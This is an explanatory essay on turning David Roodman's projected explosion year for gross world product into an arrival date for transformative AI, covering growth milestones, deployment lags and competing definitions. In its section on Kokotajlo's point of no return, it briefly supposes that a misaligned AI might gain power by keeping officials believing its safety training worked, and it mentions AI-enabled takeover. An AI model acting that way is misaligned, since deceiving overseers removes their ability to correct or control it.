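# Converting a projected growth explosion date into an arrival date for transformative AI

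## The two dates and the steps between them

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Researchers have rough estimates of GWP for the past twelve thousand years, and some have fitted curves to those estimates. The curves steepen over time, and a few, when extended, reach infinity around the middle of this century. The year in which a curve reaches infinity is its explosion year. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the explosion year is a property of the curve, not a forecast of an event. Still, some people who take the curves seriously think they point to a real development, usually transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

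David Roodman built a model of gross world product (GWP) with a median explosion year of 2047 while he was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains the model for general readers, and *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) explains it for economists. In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how he used a ruler on one of Roodman's graphs to arrive at a median of 2037 for transformative AI. The ten-year gap results from Kokotajlo's choice of a point on the curve and a definition of transformative AI, not from measuring a delay, and other choices would have given a different gap.

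### Two ways for an economy to grow

Gross world product (GWP) has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, as Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The International Monetary Fund's figures are close to that rate, at 3.5% for 2025 and a projected 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, which would cut the doubling time to two or three years.

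Growth at a constant rate is exponential. An economy that produces 100 units a year and grows by 3% annually will produce about 200 a year after 23 years, 400 after 47 and 800 after 70. The doubling time stays constant. Output eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite in every year.

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Suppose a second economy also starts at 100 units, but its first doubling takes 40 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. It produces 200 units in year 40, 400 in year 60 and 800 in year 70, when it is the same size as the first economy. The doubling times (40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + ...) add up to 80 years, so output doubles infinitely many times before year 80 and the curve reaches infinity in that year. The first economy produces about 1,060 units in year 80.

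History over the long run looks more like the second economy. Davidson cites estimates that GWP took around 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago, against about 30 now. But a good hyperbolic fit to the past does not guarantee that the explosion will happen in the projected year. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and projected, evidently tongue in cheek, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half because people started having fewer children. The curve did describe the couple of centuries before that well. Yakovenko (2025), using data up to 2023, found that population entered a hyperbolic regime around 1700, with an extrapolated explosion year of 2030.

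### Roodman's model

Roodman preferred output to population because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The ancient figures are partly guesswork and have the largest estimated margins of error. But when Roodman shifted the series down by its margin of error, the median explosion year moved only to 2050, and when he shifted it up, the median moved only to 2043.

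In its informal version, the equation he fitted to these data is:

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock

The first term represents reinvestment. Societies put part of their output into tools, skills, research and (for most of history) more people, which raise later output. The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks; if B is positive, growth speeds up. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which implies that the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about three and a half times. The term δ covers steady losses, as when machines wear out or people forget what they knew, and its estimated value is very small.

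Roodman uses a toy calculation to explain why bigger economies should grow faster. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and it produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three is like copying the whole economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology as well makes those inputs twice as productive, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is therefore four times as large, which triples each input from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold to 36. Growth accelerates because of technology, since one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. Textbook growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates unaffected by output. The model is therefore more than a curve fitted to data, although it does depend on letting output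 feed back into every input.

The random shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects carry forward. Roodman modeled them with mathematics borrowed from financial economists, who use it to price options. In some of his simulated histories, early good luck compounds. One of the first twenty explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. He then ran 10,000 simulated paths from 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 from the actual GWP of 2019, varying the fitted parameters slightly from path to path. Real GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the first batch. The median explosion year is 1527 for the paths starting in 10,000 BCE and 2047 for those starting in 2019. From the 2019 start, the probability that the explosion never comes is about 1 in 10^69.

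That last number is a property of the equation and should carry little weight. Roodman's 95% range of 2031 to 2063, or 2047 plus or minus 16 years, is a margin of error on the median. It reflects how precisely the data determine the parameters, assuming the equation has the right form. Small changes in the data can move the median outside this range. He ran three other versions, which differ in whether they include figures from before 10,000 BCE and whether they use every year after 1950 or only one per decade, and got medians of 2041, 2060 and 2073.

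The equation also fits the last two centuries worse than its overall fit suggests. Roodman refitted it using only the data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The observations since 1990 have all been on the low side. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model's median for growth in 2020 was 7%, even with data through 2019, when actual growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years. The equation sets the growth rate from the level of GWP and does not directly account for recent growth. The path to 2047 therefore starts from a growth rate about twice the real one, and the gap remains in the IMF's latest figures.

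Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that the model has been pushed past the range in which it is accurate, rather than as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He also points out that the model assumes innovations spread around the globe instantly, whereas real ones take time to adopt, and that this delay alone rules out infinite output. He still concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, some large economic acceleration will happen, and that AI is the most plausible way for that to happen.

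### Why anyone wants an AI date from it

Forecasters distinguish an inside view, which reasons from the details of a case, from an outside view, which relies on comparable cases or long trends and ignores the particular mechanism. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that adding outside views to inside ones makes predictions more accurate. Most forecasts of transformative AI are inside views. For instance, Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, relying partly on estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson considers these probabilities very high for an extraordinary claim and asks whether economic trends give reason to dismiss them. If the trends were strong evidence for 3% growth until 2100, they would rule out AI that raises growth to 20 or 30% by then.

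In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson considers the argument that long-run history suggests 30% growth is coming soon, that only transformative AI could plausibly cause it, and that transformative AI is therefore coming soon. He rejects this argument as unreliable. Its appeal is that Roodman's model uses no data on chips or algorithms, so if it pointed to the same decades as the AI forecasts, the agreement would seem to count as evidence. Before giving his 2037 date, Kokotajlo also warns that nobody should use the model to predict transformative AI, because forecasts such as Cotra's draw on more relevant information. He still thinks the model is useful against people who call transformative AI unprecedented or inconsistent with historical trends. That seems right, but this much more modest use requires only the shape of the curve, not a date.

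The growth curve contains no assumptions about AI, but converting its explosion date into an arrival date for transformative AI requires many.

### From a working system to a published figure

If AI does bring about explosive growth, it will do so in two steps. First, somebody builds a system able to do the relevant work. The date this happens is the capability date. Then firms, laboratories and governments adopt the system until it matters to the whole economy. The time this takes is the deployment lag, and it can be long. Davidson dates the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States to the period from 1880 to 1950.

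Wide use then takes further time to show up in measured output, a delay called the output lag. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports that the IMF credits AI investment with helping to hold up world growth in 2026, but also warns that the money is going into chips, data centres and power generation before widespread productivity gains have appeared. A new data centre counts towards output when it is built, whether or not its systems ever make anyone more productive. So AI can raise GWP a little before it brings the productivity gains that the conversion is about.

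Finally, statisticians have to publish the growth figure. In October 2025 the IMF projected growth of 3.2% for that year, according to *IMF warns of dim outlook for world economy hit by rolling shocks* (Curran, 2025). A year later its figure for 2025 was 3.5%. Not all of that change is revision of past data, because the first figure was a projection for a year still under way. A few tenths of a point would hardly matter to someone looking for growth of 30%, so this step is the smallest concern in converting one date to the other.

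Working backwards along the chain gives a simple sum:

capability date = date of the growth milestone − output lag − deployment lag

A growth milestone here is a finite point on the curve, such as the first year of 30% growth. Anyone doing the conversion has to choose the milestone and specify which AI event the answer refers to, since some definitions of transformative AI require that the effects have occurred and others only that they be possible. The two lags must come from another source, because the growth curve has no separate term for either. The conversion also needs a way to carry the uncertainty through, because subtracting one best guess from another discards the spread in both.

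The calculation also assumes that AI causes the milestone, which would be wrong if something else set off explosive growth. Very capable AI could also exist without causing explosive growth, and economists disagree widely about how likely that is. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's expectation that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with the view that it could push world growth above 30% a year. On the first view, the milestone might never arrive, even long after a very capable system exists, so there would be no date to subtract from.

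Even the choice of growth milestone, which involves AI least, affects the arrival date. In Roodman's model, the median first year of 30% growth is 2043, so starting from that milestone instead of the explosion year makes the estimated arrival four years earlier, before any adjustment for lags.

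## Choosing the point on the growth curve

The explosion year in Roodman's model is the wrong number to convert, although it gets more attention than any other. Subtracting lags from a date makes sense only if something happens on that date, and output will not become infinite in 2047 or any other year.

Roodman writes that "time lags forestall infinities", as his toy economy illustrates. Its output rises from 1 unit to 4 and then to 36 over two generations. Continuing the calculation gives 1,764 units after the third generation and about 3.3 million after the fourth. Output soon becomes implausibly large but never infinite, because this economy reinvests once per generation, whereas the fitted equation assumes continuous reinvestment.

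The smooth curve also gives implausible values before 2047. Roodman's simplest fitted version reaches $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. In his technical paper, Roodman suggests that the continuous approximation may be good enough for an economy growing by 1% a year, but perhaps not for one growing by 1% an hour. The curve reaches 1% an hour about a week before the explosion. The approximation presumably fails long before that, since few technologies spread through the world economy in even a year. This is a reason to prefer a milestone well before the explosion year, where the curve's growth rates are still conceivable.

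### Working out the milestones

Without the random shocks and the very small loss term, Roodman's equation is:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Here Y is GWP, t is time in years, dY/dt is the amount by which GWP rises per year, and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^B. Solving the equation gives the path of GWP, with T as the explosion year:

Y = [aB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

Substituting this path into the growth rate makes the constant a cancel out:

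g = 1 / (B(T − t))

The growth rate depends only on B and the number of years left until the explosion. It doubles each time the remaining time halves. The calculations below use Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B.

The formula can be tested against past growth. With T = 2047, it implies that growth should have reached 0.03% a year around 4000 BCE, 0.3% around 1440 and 3% around 1986. According to Davidson, growth in Roodman's data first exceeded those rates in 5000 BCE, in 1400 and shortly after 1900. The first two dates are close for a series that spans twelve thousand years. But the world reached 3% about eighty years earlier than the formula implies and then stayed near that rate, while the formula's growth rate continues to rise after 1986. This mismatch causes most of the trouble with the input date.

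For 30% growth, the formula gives 1/(0.55 × 0.30), or 6.1 years before the explosion. This treats 30% as a continuous rate, which compounds to 35% over a full year. Growth of 30% over a full year corresponds to a continuous rate of 26%, which the curve reaches 6.9 years before the explosion. Either way, if the explosion date is 2047, growth reaches 30% in about 2040.

Some definitions of transformative AI use a doubling time instead. If a doubling takes D years and starts n years before the explosion, the solution above requires that:

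(n / (n − D))^(1/B) = 2

With B at 0.55, n is about 3.15 times D. A four-year doubling therefore starts about twelve and a half years before the explosion, in 2034, and a three-year doubling starts about nine and a half years before it, in mid-2037. A one-year doubling starts in late 2043. The three-year figure agrees well with the GWP doubling between 2037 and 2040 that Kokotajlo read off Roodman's graph with a ruler.

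These distances are fairly robust to the choice of data. Roodman's four versions of the data give values of B from 0.43 to 0.63, and across that range growth reaches 30% between five and nine years before the explosion. By comparison, the explosion year varies by 32 years across the four versions.

Davidson's simulations of Roodman's model put the median first year of 30% growth in 2043, about three years later than the formula does. The simulations include random shocks, which the formula leaves out, and these can shift the dates in two ways. First, shocks slow the typical path, because a percentage loss has a larger effect than an equal percentage gain. An economy that shrinks by 10% and then grows by 10% ends up 1% smaller. Without shocks, Roodman's fitted parameters would put the explosion about 25 years after 2019, in 2044 or 2045, whereas the median with shocks is 2047. Second, shocks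 scatter the paths, and a lucky year can push a path past 30% growth early, so the gap between the median dates of two milestones can differ from the gap the formula gives.

The other reason is that a computer simulation has to advance in finite steps. Growth in each step depends on GWP at the start of that step, so the simulation falls slightly behind the continuous curve. If an economy starts at 7% growth and the calculation updates GWP only once a year, 30% growth arrives at least two years later than on the continuous curve. Either effect could account for much of the gap. Which one does hardly matters, because the three-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty about where the curve should start.

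### Starting from the growth the world actually has

The same formula gives the time left until the explosion for any current growth rate:

T − t = 1 / (Bg)

With Roodman's fitted parameters and 2019 GWP, the growth equation gives a rate of 7.1% for that year, about twice the 3.5% at which GWP had actually been growing. Frontier economies, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes, had been growing at closer to 2%. Davidson therefore made the model start from each of these lower rates to see how the date of 30% growth changed.

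| Growth in 2020 | Years to explosion (formula) | 30% growth (formula) | 30% growth (Davidson's median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 26 | about 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 52 | about 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 91 | about 2105 | 2110 or later |

The formula gives somewhat earlier dates than the simulations in every row, but it reproduces the pattern. Davidson describes his adjustments as hacky, and he tried two for the 2% start. The simpler one multiplies the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step, which gave a median of 2110. In the formula, this means multiplying the constant a by 2/7, which makes the wait for the explosion 7/2 times as long. The other, which he calls the growth multiplier, gave medians between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale.

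The starting rate matters so much because the early doublings of the growth rate take the longest. According to the formula, growth takes 26 years to go from 3.5% to 7%, then 13 years to reach 14%, then six and a half to reach 28%. An economy starting at 2% spends 65 of its 91 years getting to 7%. Davidson points out that 7% is halfway from 2% to 24% in doublings of the growth rate, but it is more than three quarters of the way in years. Roodman's projection therefore starts after most of those years have passed.

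Choosing the four-year doubling as the milestone instead of 30% growth moves the input date by about six years, while choosing a starting growth rate of 2% instead of 7% moves it by about 65. The starting growth rate therefore matters far more, although the milestone is easier to argue about.

### A projected date that keeps moving

The gap between 7% and 3.5% is more worrying because it did not open up recently. Kokotajlo gives the explosion years that Roodman's model produces using only data up to a given year. The table below lists them with the average growth of GWP since the previous row, calculated from Roodman's data.

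| Data up to | Average growth since previous row | Projected explosion year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | – | 2029 | 89 |
| 1950 | 0.6% | 2045 | 95 |
| 1960 | 4.7% | 2020 | 60 |
| 1970 | 5.0% | 2010 | 40 |
| 1980 | 3.8% | 2014 | 34 |
| 1990 | 3.1% | 2022 | 32 |
| 2000 | 3.1% | 2031 | 31 |
| 2010 | 3.9% | 2038 | 28 |
| 2019 | 3.6% | 2047 | 28 |

The slow growth of the 1940s moved the projected explosion date 16 years later. Two decades of growth near 5% then moved it 35 years earlier. Since 1970, growth has been between 3% and 4%, and the date has moved 37 years later over 49 years. Four of the projected explosion years (2010, 2014, 2020 and 2022) have passed.

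Kokotajlo compares this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. The comparison is slightly unfair because the projected wait shrank from 40 years in 1970 to 28 in 2010, though it did not shrink over the next nine years.

Under the formula, the projected explosion date slips when GWP grows more slowly than the model predicts. A year of growth at half the model's rate brings the explosion only half a year nearer, so the projected date becomes half a year later. Growth is currently about half the model's rate, at 3.5% against 7%. Re-estimating the parameters on the new, slower data delays the date further, which is how it slipped nine years between 2010 and 2019. If growth since 2019 has averaged 3.5% or less, the projected date would now be 2050 or later even with the old parameters.

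Changes to the ancient data can also move the date, but by less. When Roodman stops the series in 2000, he gets 2031, the same date as in Kokotajlo's table. Replacing his figures with the economist Brad De Long's estimates of historical output brings the date forward to 2022.

The projected date has been slipping for half a century. Kokotajlo speculates that anyone who still wants to use the model should push his median of 2037 back significantly and widen the spread a lot. The economy is growing more slowly than the model predicts, and that will probably continue for a while. But faster periods have happened before, and one could start at any time, perhaps because of transformative AI itself. This reading of the record seems sensible, but it removes most of the projection's appeal, because the date now depends on when the slow period ends, which forecasters can't infer from the curve.

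### Which growth rate to start from

The case for keeping 7% is that it uses the whole record. The relation between the size of the economy and its growth rate holds up reasonably well over twelve thousand years, and a few slow decades need not overturn it. The equation has also been wrong in the other direction, badly underestimating growth in the nineteenth century. Davidson says his adjustments may go too far if recent growth has been surprisingly slow, and he does not claim they improve the model. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and that it is hard to tell whether the present one is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause".

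The slowdown may be a pause, but starting from 7% growth assumes that the pause ended in 2019 and that growth immediately doubled to make up the lost ground. Someone could accept everything Roodman says about past slowdowns, and allow that this one may end someday, without believing that.

The 3.5% rate has the advantage that it is GWP's actual average growth over twenty years and, like the milestone, is a rate of GWP growth. Its weakness is that part of it looks temporary. Poorer countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, and as Roodman says, there is only so much catching up to do. Population growth, which also contributes, is slowing. Roodman considers it reasonable, on an inside view, to expect GWP growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century.

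The 2% rate excludes these temporary contributions. Frontier output per person has grown at about that rate for 150 years, and according to Roodman, only growth at the frontier can permanently raise output per person worldwide. But GWP is not growing at 2%. A forecaster who starts from 2% and projects forward to 30% GWP growth is mixing growth in frontier output per person with growth in GWP, and gets a later date partly for that reason.

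Using frontier data throughout also fails to produce a usable date. Roodman fitted his model to income per person in France, which he used to represent the frontier, and got a median explosion year of 2065 with a standard error of 43 years. When the same fitted model is run from 10,000 BCE, income per person in the typical simulation explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman considers the model less suited to income per person than to total output, and these results support his view.

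3.5% seems the best default for dating a GWP milestone, with 2% as a check on how much later the date might be. Davidson also puts more weight on the adjusted versions than on Roodman's original when he reasons from the outside view alone. In his longer report, he suggests relying more on recent data for the near future, since those data are better, and increasingly on the long-run series for more distant dates. By that rule, the long-run series should get the least weight for near-term projections, such as 30% growth in the early 2040s.

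The projected date still slips when the forecaster starts from actual growth. A forecaster who applied the formula in 1970, using the 5% growth of the 1960s, would have expected the explosion in 2006. Using the 3.1% growth of the 1980s in 1990 would have given 2049, and using 3.5% in 2020 gives 2072. All these calculations assume that growth immediately starts accelerating again at the long-run pace. While growth stays flat, the wait stays the same length, so the projected date becomes a year later with each year that passes.

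Whether growth starts accelerating again depends on why it stopped, which has a lot to do with people having fewer children as they got richer. There is little sign so far that acceleration has resumed. On the path that starts at 3.5% in 2020 and leads to 30% growth in the 2060s or 2070s, GWP growth would reach about 4% by 2026, but the IMF projects 3.1% for that year.

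## Choosing which AI event to date

A forecaster who starts from the world's actual growth rate gets 30% growth in the 2060s or 2070s. How much to subtract from that date depends on what counts as the arrival of transformative AI. Under one definition, the forecaster subtracts nothing, because transformative AI arrives in the year growth takes off. Under others, a system could qualify decades earlier, or even if growth never takes off.

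### Growth that has happened and growth that would happen

Davidson takes Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI to be AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year. AI in this sense arrives when growth reaches the threshold, so both lags are zero by definition and the arrival date is the milestone date. The range adds a little uncertainty, because under the growth formula GWP growth passes 20% about three years before it passes 30%. However, this date marks an economic event, and the AI system that caused it may have existed for years by then.

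Cotra's definition of transformative AI includes a condition that the paraphrase omits. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo quotes Cotra's definition as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". The definition therefore gives a capability date, because a system qualifies as soon as it exists, provided it would have this effect if people adopted it.

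In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined a transformative system as one that would make the economy double every two and a half years if somebody dropped it into today's world. Her reference point is a virtual worker that can do what a human can do remotely, at about the same quality, cost and speed. She considers such a worker sufficient but not quite necessary for AI to be transformative.

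A forecaster converting a growth date to Cotra's event still has to subtract both lags in full, because assuming away the deployment lag does not shorten the actual delay. If the lags totaled fifteen years, 30% growth in 2066 would put transformative AI in 2066 under Davidson's paraphrase and in 2051 under Cotra's wording. Kokotajlo's date of 2037 makes no allowance for either lag, so it fits Davidson's paraphrase better than the wording Kokotajlo quotes.

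Cotra's forecast, with a median of about 2050, estimates when somebody could afford the computation needed to train a transformative system. She uses that date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She told Filan that the actual arrival could come sooner if several specialised systems did the job together, or later if developers lacked the data or training environments. So even if a converted growth date were also 2050, the two forecasts would be for slightly different events.

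### The industrial revolution as a yardstick

The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), which defines transformative AI as AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could precipitate such a transition long before the transition is complete. A later note by Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky led work on the subject, suggests that developments in AI might more or less lock in the impact decades before most of it occurs, just as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810. If so, about ninety years passed between lock-in and the first 3% growth, although it is hard to be confident in 1810 rather than 1780 or 1840.

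The comparison to the industrial revolution is also imprecise. GWP grew about fifteenfold between 1940 and 2019, far more than in the first eighty years of the industrial revolution, so one could argue that computers have already set off a comparable transition. Open Philanthropy means something much larger than that, but the definition alone does not specify the threshold.

Karnofsky also gives a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in several ways. One is the ability to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing humans. Researchers could test a system for this ability when it is built. Another is the ability to do everything human scientists would do in developing a technology that people ultimately credit with driving the transition. A third is AI-based surveillance or weapons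 becoming the main driver of the transition. The last two depend on a judgment historians could make only afterwards, so a forecaster would not know at the time that the event had occurred. Karnofsky notes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

Small changes in how transformative AI is defined can move its arrival date a long way. The economists' *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes to Karnofsky a definition in which the transition must also happen over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions, which excludes a slow transformation however large. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four earlier definitions, including Dafoe's, under which AI need only be able to lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Another in that list, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, requires AI to transform society by replacing humans in a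 large portion of economically useful work, such as half or more. Under Dafoe's definition, the whole deployment lag has to be subtracted from the explosion date. Under Gruetzemacher's, most of that lag is over once AI has replaced the workers, so mainly the output lag is left to subtract. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* also treats widespread automation as the key event.

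### Capability without any economic condition

Many forecasts predict when AI will reach a certain capability, without considering its effect on the economy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Karnofsky describes high-level machine intelligence as able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. An Open Philanthropy report on the speed of AI progress uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily automate", weighted by their economic value in 2020. Karnofsky later took a similar approach in *Forecasting transformative AI*, which focuses on systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress.

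These definitions are closer to what most people want to know, but they make the lag between AI's arrival and explosive growth an empirical question, and explosive growth may never follow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted because regulation or physical bottlenecks in production could limit growth. According to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth across the models it reviews, while automating research alone might not. The research systems Karnofsky has in mind could therefore exist for a long time without growth accelerating, if production still needed human labour.

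Survey answers depend heavily on wording, even when the questions don't mention growth. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines able to do all tasks and 2116 for machines able to do all occupations, according to the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). A machine able to do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap looks like evidence that researchers answer these questions inconsistently, which is a reason not to treat any one capability date as firm. The gap is not an estimate of the deployment lag, because both questions concern what machines could do.

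### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should instead date the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this to happen over an extended period rather than on a single day. It might come when a developer deploys a dangerous system, when the system finishes training, or years before that if less advanced AI has already made the situation too hard to correct. His disagreement with Cotra is more about which event matters than about how to forecast it. A comment on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* calls it the best thing written on the subject, but urges people to use it to forecast the point of no return instead of transformative AI.

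He argues against using output as a proxy, starting from the premise that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of advances in AI (he considers other causes of faster growth unlikely in the near term). But the two may result from different capabilities, and may follow those capabilities after different delays. Anyone who expects them to coincide has to show that the capabilities arrive together and that the delays are similar.

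Kokotajlo describes many scenarios in which AI could become dangerous before economic growth accelerates. Accelerating the whole economy might require designing new products and robots, building factories, and displacing companies that have already paid their fixed costs. Political or military takeover could be quicker; Cortés needed two years to conquer Mexico. Automating millions of jobs also requires AI that is cheaper than the workers, whereas a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one very capable adviser. A misaligned system might not have to seize power if officials already believed that its safety training had worked; it would only have to maintain that belief. Rival states might also keep their best AI off the market, so that growth stayed low while the danger rose.

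One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some acceleration in growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that raising growth requires automating an unusually large share of human tasks. If that share were 30%, he would not find it crazy that the automated tasks already included enough to cause a point of no return. His reply shows that the point of no return could come before the acceleration, but not that it probably would. He admits that his arguments are inconclusive and that the point of no return could also come with the acceleration or years after it. This uncertainty is still enough to rule out the conversion, because a forecaster who does not know which event comes first does not know whether to subtract the lag or add it.

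### Was growth already unusual in 1700?

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is conventionally dated from around 1760, and GWP growth accelerated around 1850. He argues that non-Western societies had therefore passed something like a point of no return while GWP was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity.

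Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He expects a slow takeoff, in which GWP doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and he replied that growth in 1700 was already very fast by historical standards. He used population figures, which gave these annual growth rates:

| Period | Britain | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
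| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Kokotajlo answered that 0.14% did not look exceptional, because his GWP figures showed faster growth in several earlier centuries. Christiano pointed out that the rate is hard to sustain. Growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in 500 years, and from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE it would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas a rough estimate of the actual increase is 50 times. Populations can grow quickly for a century while recovering from a disaster, so a fair comparison has to include both the disaster and the recovery.

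He also put the example in modern terms, as if US output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, and an observer announced only at the end of the second doubling that growth might be entering a new phase. Christiano said that such a future would not surprise him.

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth would probably accelerate there first. He also accepted that his imagined observer looked rather silly, and that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a wide gap between output and the point of no return. He still held that such a gap is plausible and that the point of no return had passed by 1700. In a later review, he still expected the point of no return for AI to come before growth accelerates. Christiano still expected the opposite, partly because he thinks AI products will take much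 less time to develop than earlier technologies did.

Roodman's curve supports Christiano on the narrower dispute. Growth in 1700 could be on the old trend and still be accelerating, because the trend itself is hyperbolic. With an explosion year of 2047, the growth formula gives 0.17% a year in 1000 and 0.52% in 1700, so the growth rate had tripled, and somebody with good data could have noticed.

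Kokotajlo's example still applies to the conversion after this correction, because the milestone being converted is a tenfold rise in growth rather than its first noticeable increase, and GWP growth did not reach 3% until two centuries after 1700. Christiano has compared a slow AI takeoff to the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, which would shrink those two centuries to between two and twenty years. It would be unwise to use that range as an estimate, because it rests on one case, and Europeans built their empires with ships and guns before the steam engine raised growth. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

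### Measurability

One argument for using output is that statisticians can measure it, whereas there is no official measure of the point of no return. Kokotajlo answers that an imprecise definition of what people care about is better than a precise definition of something else. He is also optimistic about finding better proxies, and agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be significantly better than GWP.

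His answer is convincing for someone deciding how soon safety work has to be finished, but less so for someone who wants to check a forecast, since people could disagree for years about whether the point of no return had passed. Share prices do not settle that disagreement either, because they respond to expected profits, and some of his scenarios involve AI that never earns any.

### Trying the definitions on hard cases

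In the first case below, which is Kokotajlo's, a government and a technology company build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. In the others, either a human-level system costs no more than a worker but its owner won't sell it, or everybody uses such a system but GWP grows by only 5% a year. The entries show whether the event has occurred.

| Event | $10,000 an hour | Withheld from sale | Universal use, 5% growth |
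|---|---|---|---|
| AI has driven growth to 20–30% | No | No | No |
| AI would speed growth tenfold if used wherever profitable | Not until it is cheaper | Probably | No |
| AI has set off a transition like the industrial revolution | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly |
| Human-level AI exists, at any cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Point of no return | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The expensive system fails Cotra's test because hardly anybody could use it profitably. It would also fail Karnofsky's test based on jobs, which requires costs similar to a human worker's. It might still qualify as a scientist, since a working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, which a government could easily pay for help with an important enough problem. The wait for cheaper AI is part of the deployment lag under a definition that ignores cost, but comes before the capability date under Cotra's. If the price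 halved every year, it would take about nine years to fall below $20 an hour, so the treatment of cost alone could move the answer by that much.

The length of the lag for the withheld system depends on its owner. Cotra's condition handles this well because it concerns what would happen if people used the system, but a forecaster could not use data on how fast companies adopt technology to predict when a government will release a system.

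The most awkward case for Cotra is universal use of AI with only 5% growth. The system would match the virtual worker she considers sufficient but fail the definition that worker is meant to illustrate. Life might still change enormously, because 5% growth multiplies output about 130 times in a century, compared with 19 times at 3%. Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution could cover such a change. But if growth never reached 30%, the lag from human-level AI to 30% growth would be infinite.

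Forecasters can partly check whether any of these events has happened as of late 2026. World growth of about 3% this year rules out the event in Davidson's paraphrase. It does not rule out Cotra's, because many profitable uses of AI may remain untried. But there is no good evidence that existing systems would make the economy double every two and a half years if everybody used them, or that they can do most of the world's jobs unaided. In February, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected even "weakly general AI" only in 2028, according to *Futures of Intelligence*. We cannot tell from the growth figure whether the point of no return has passed.

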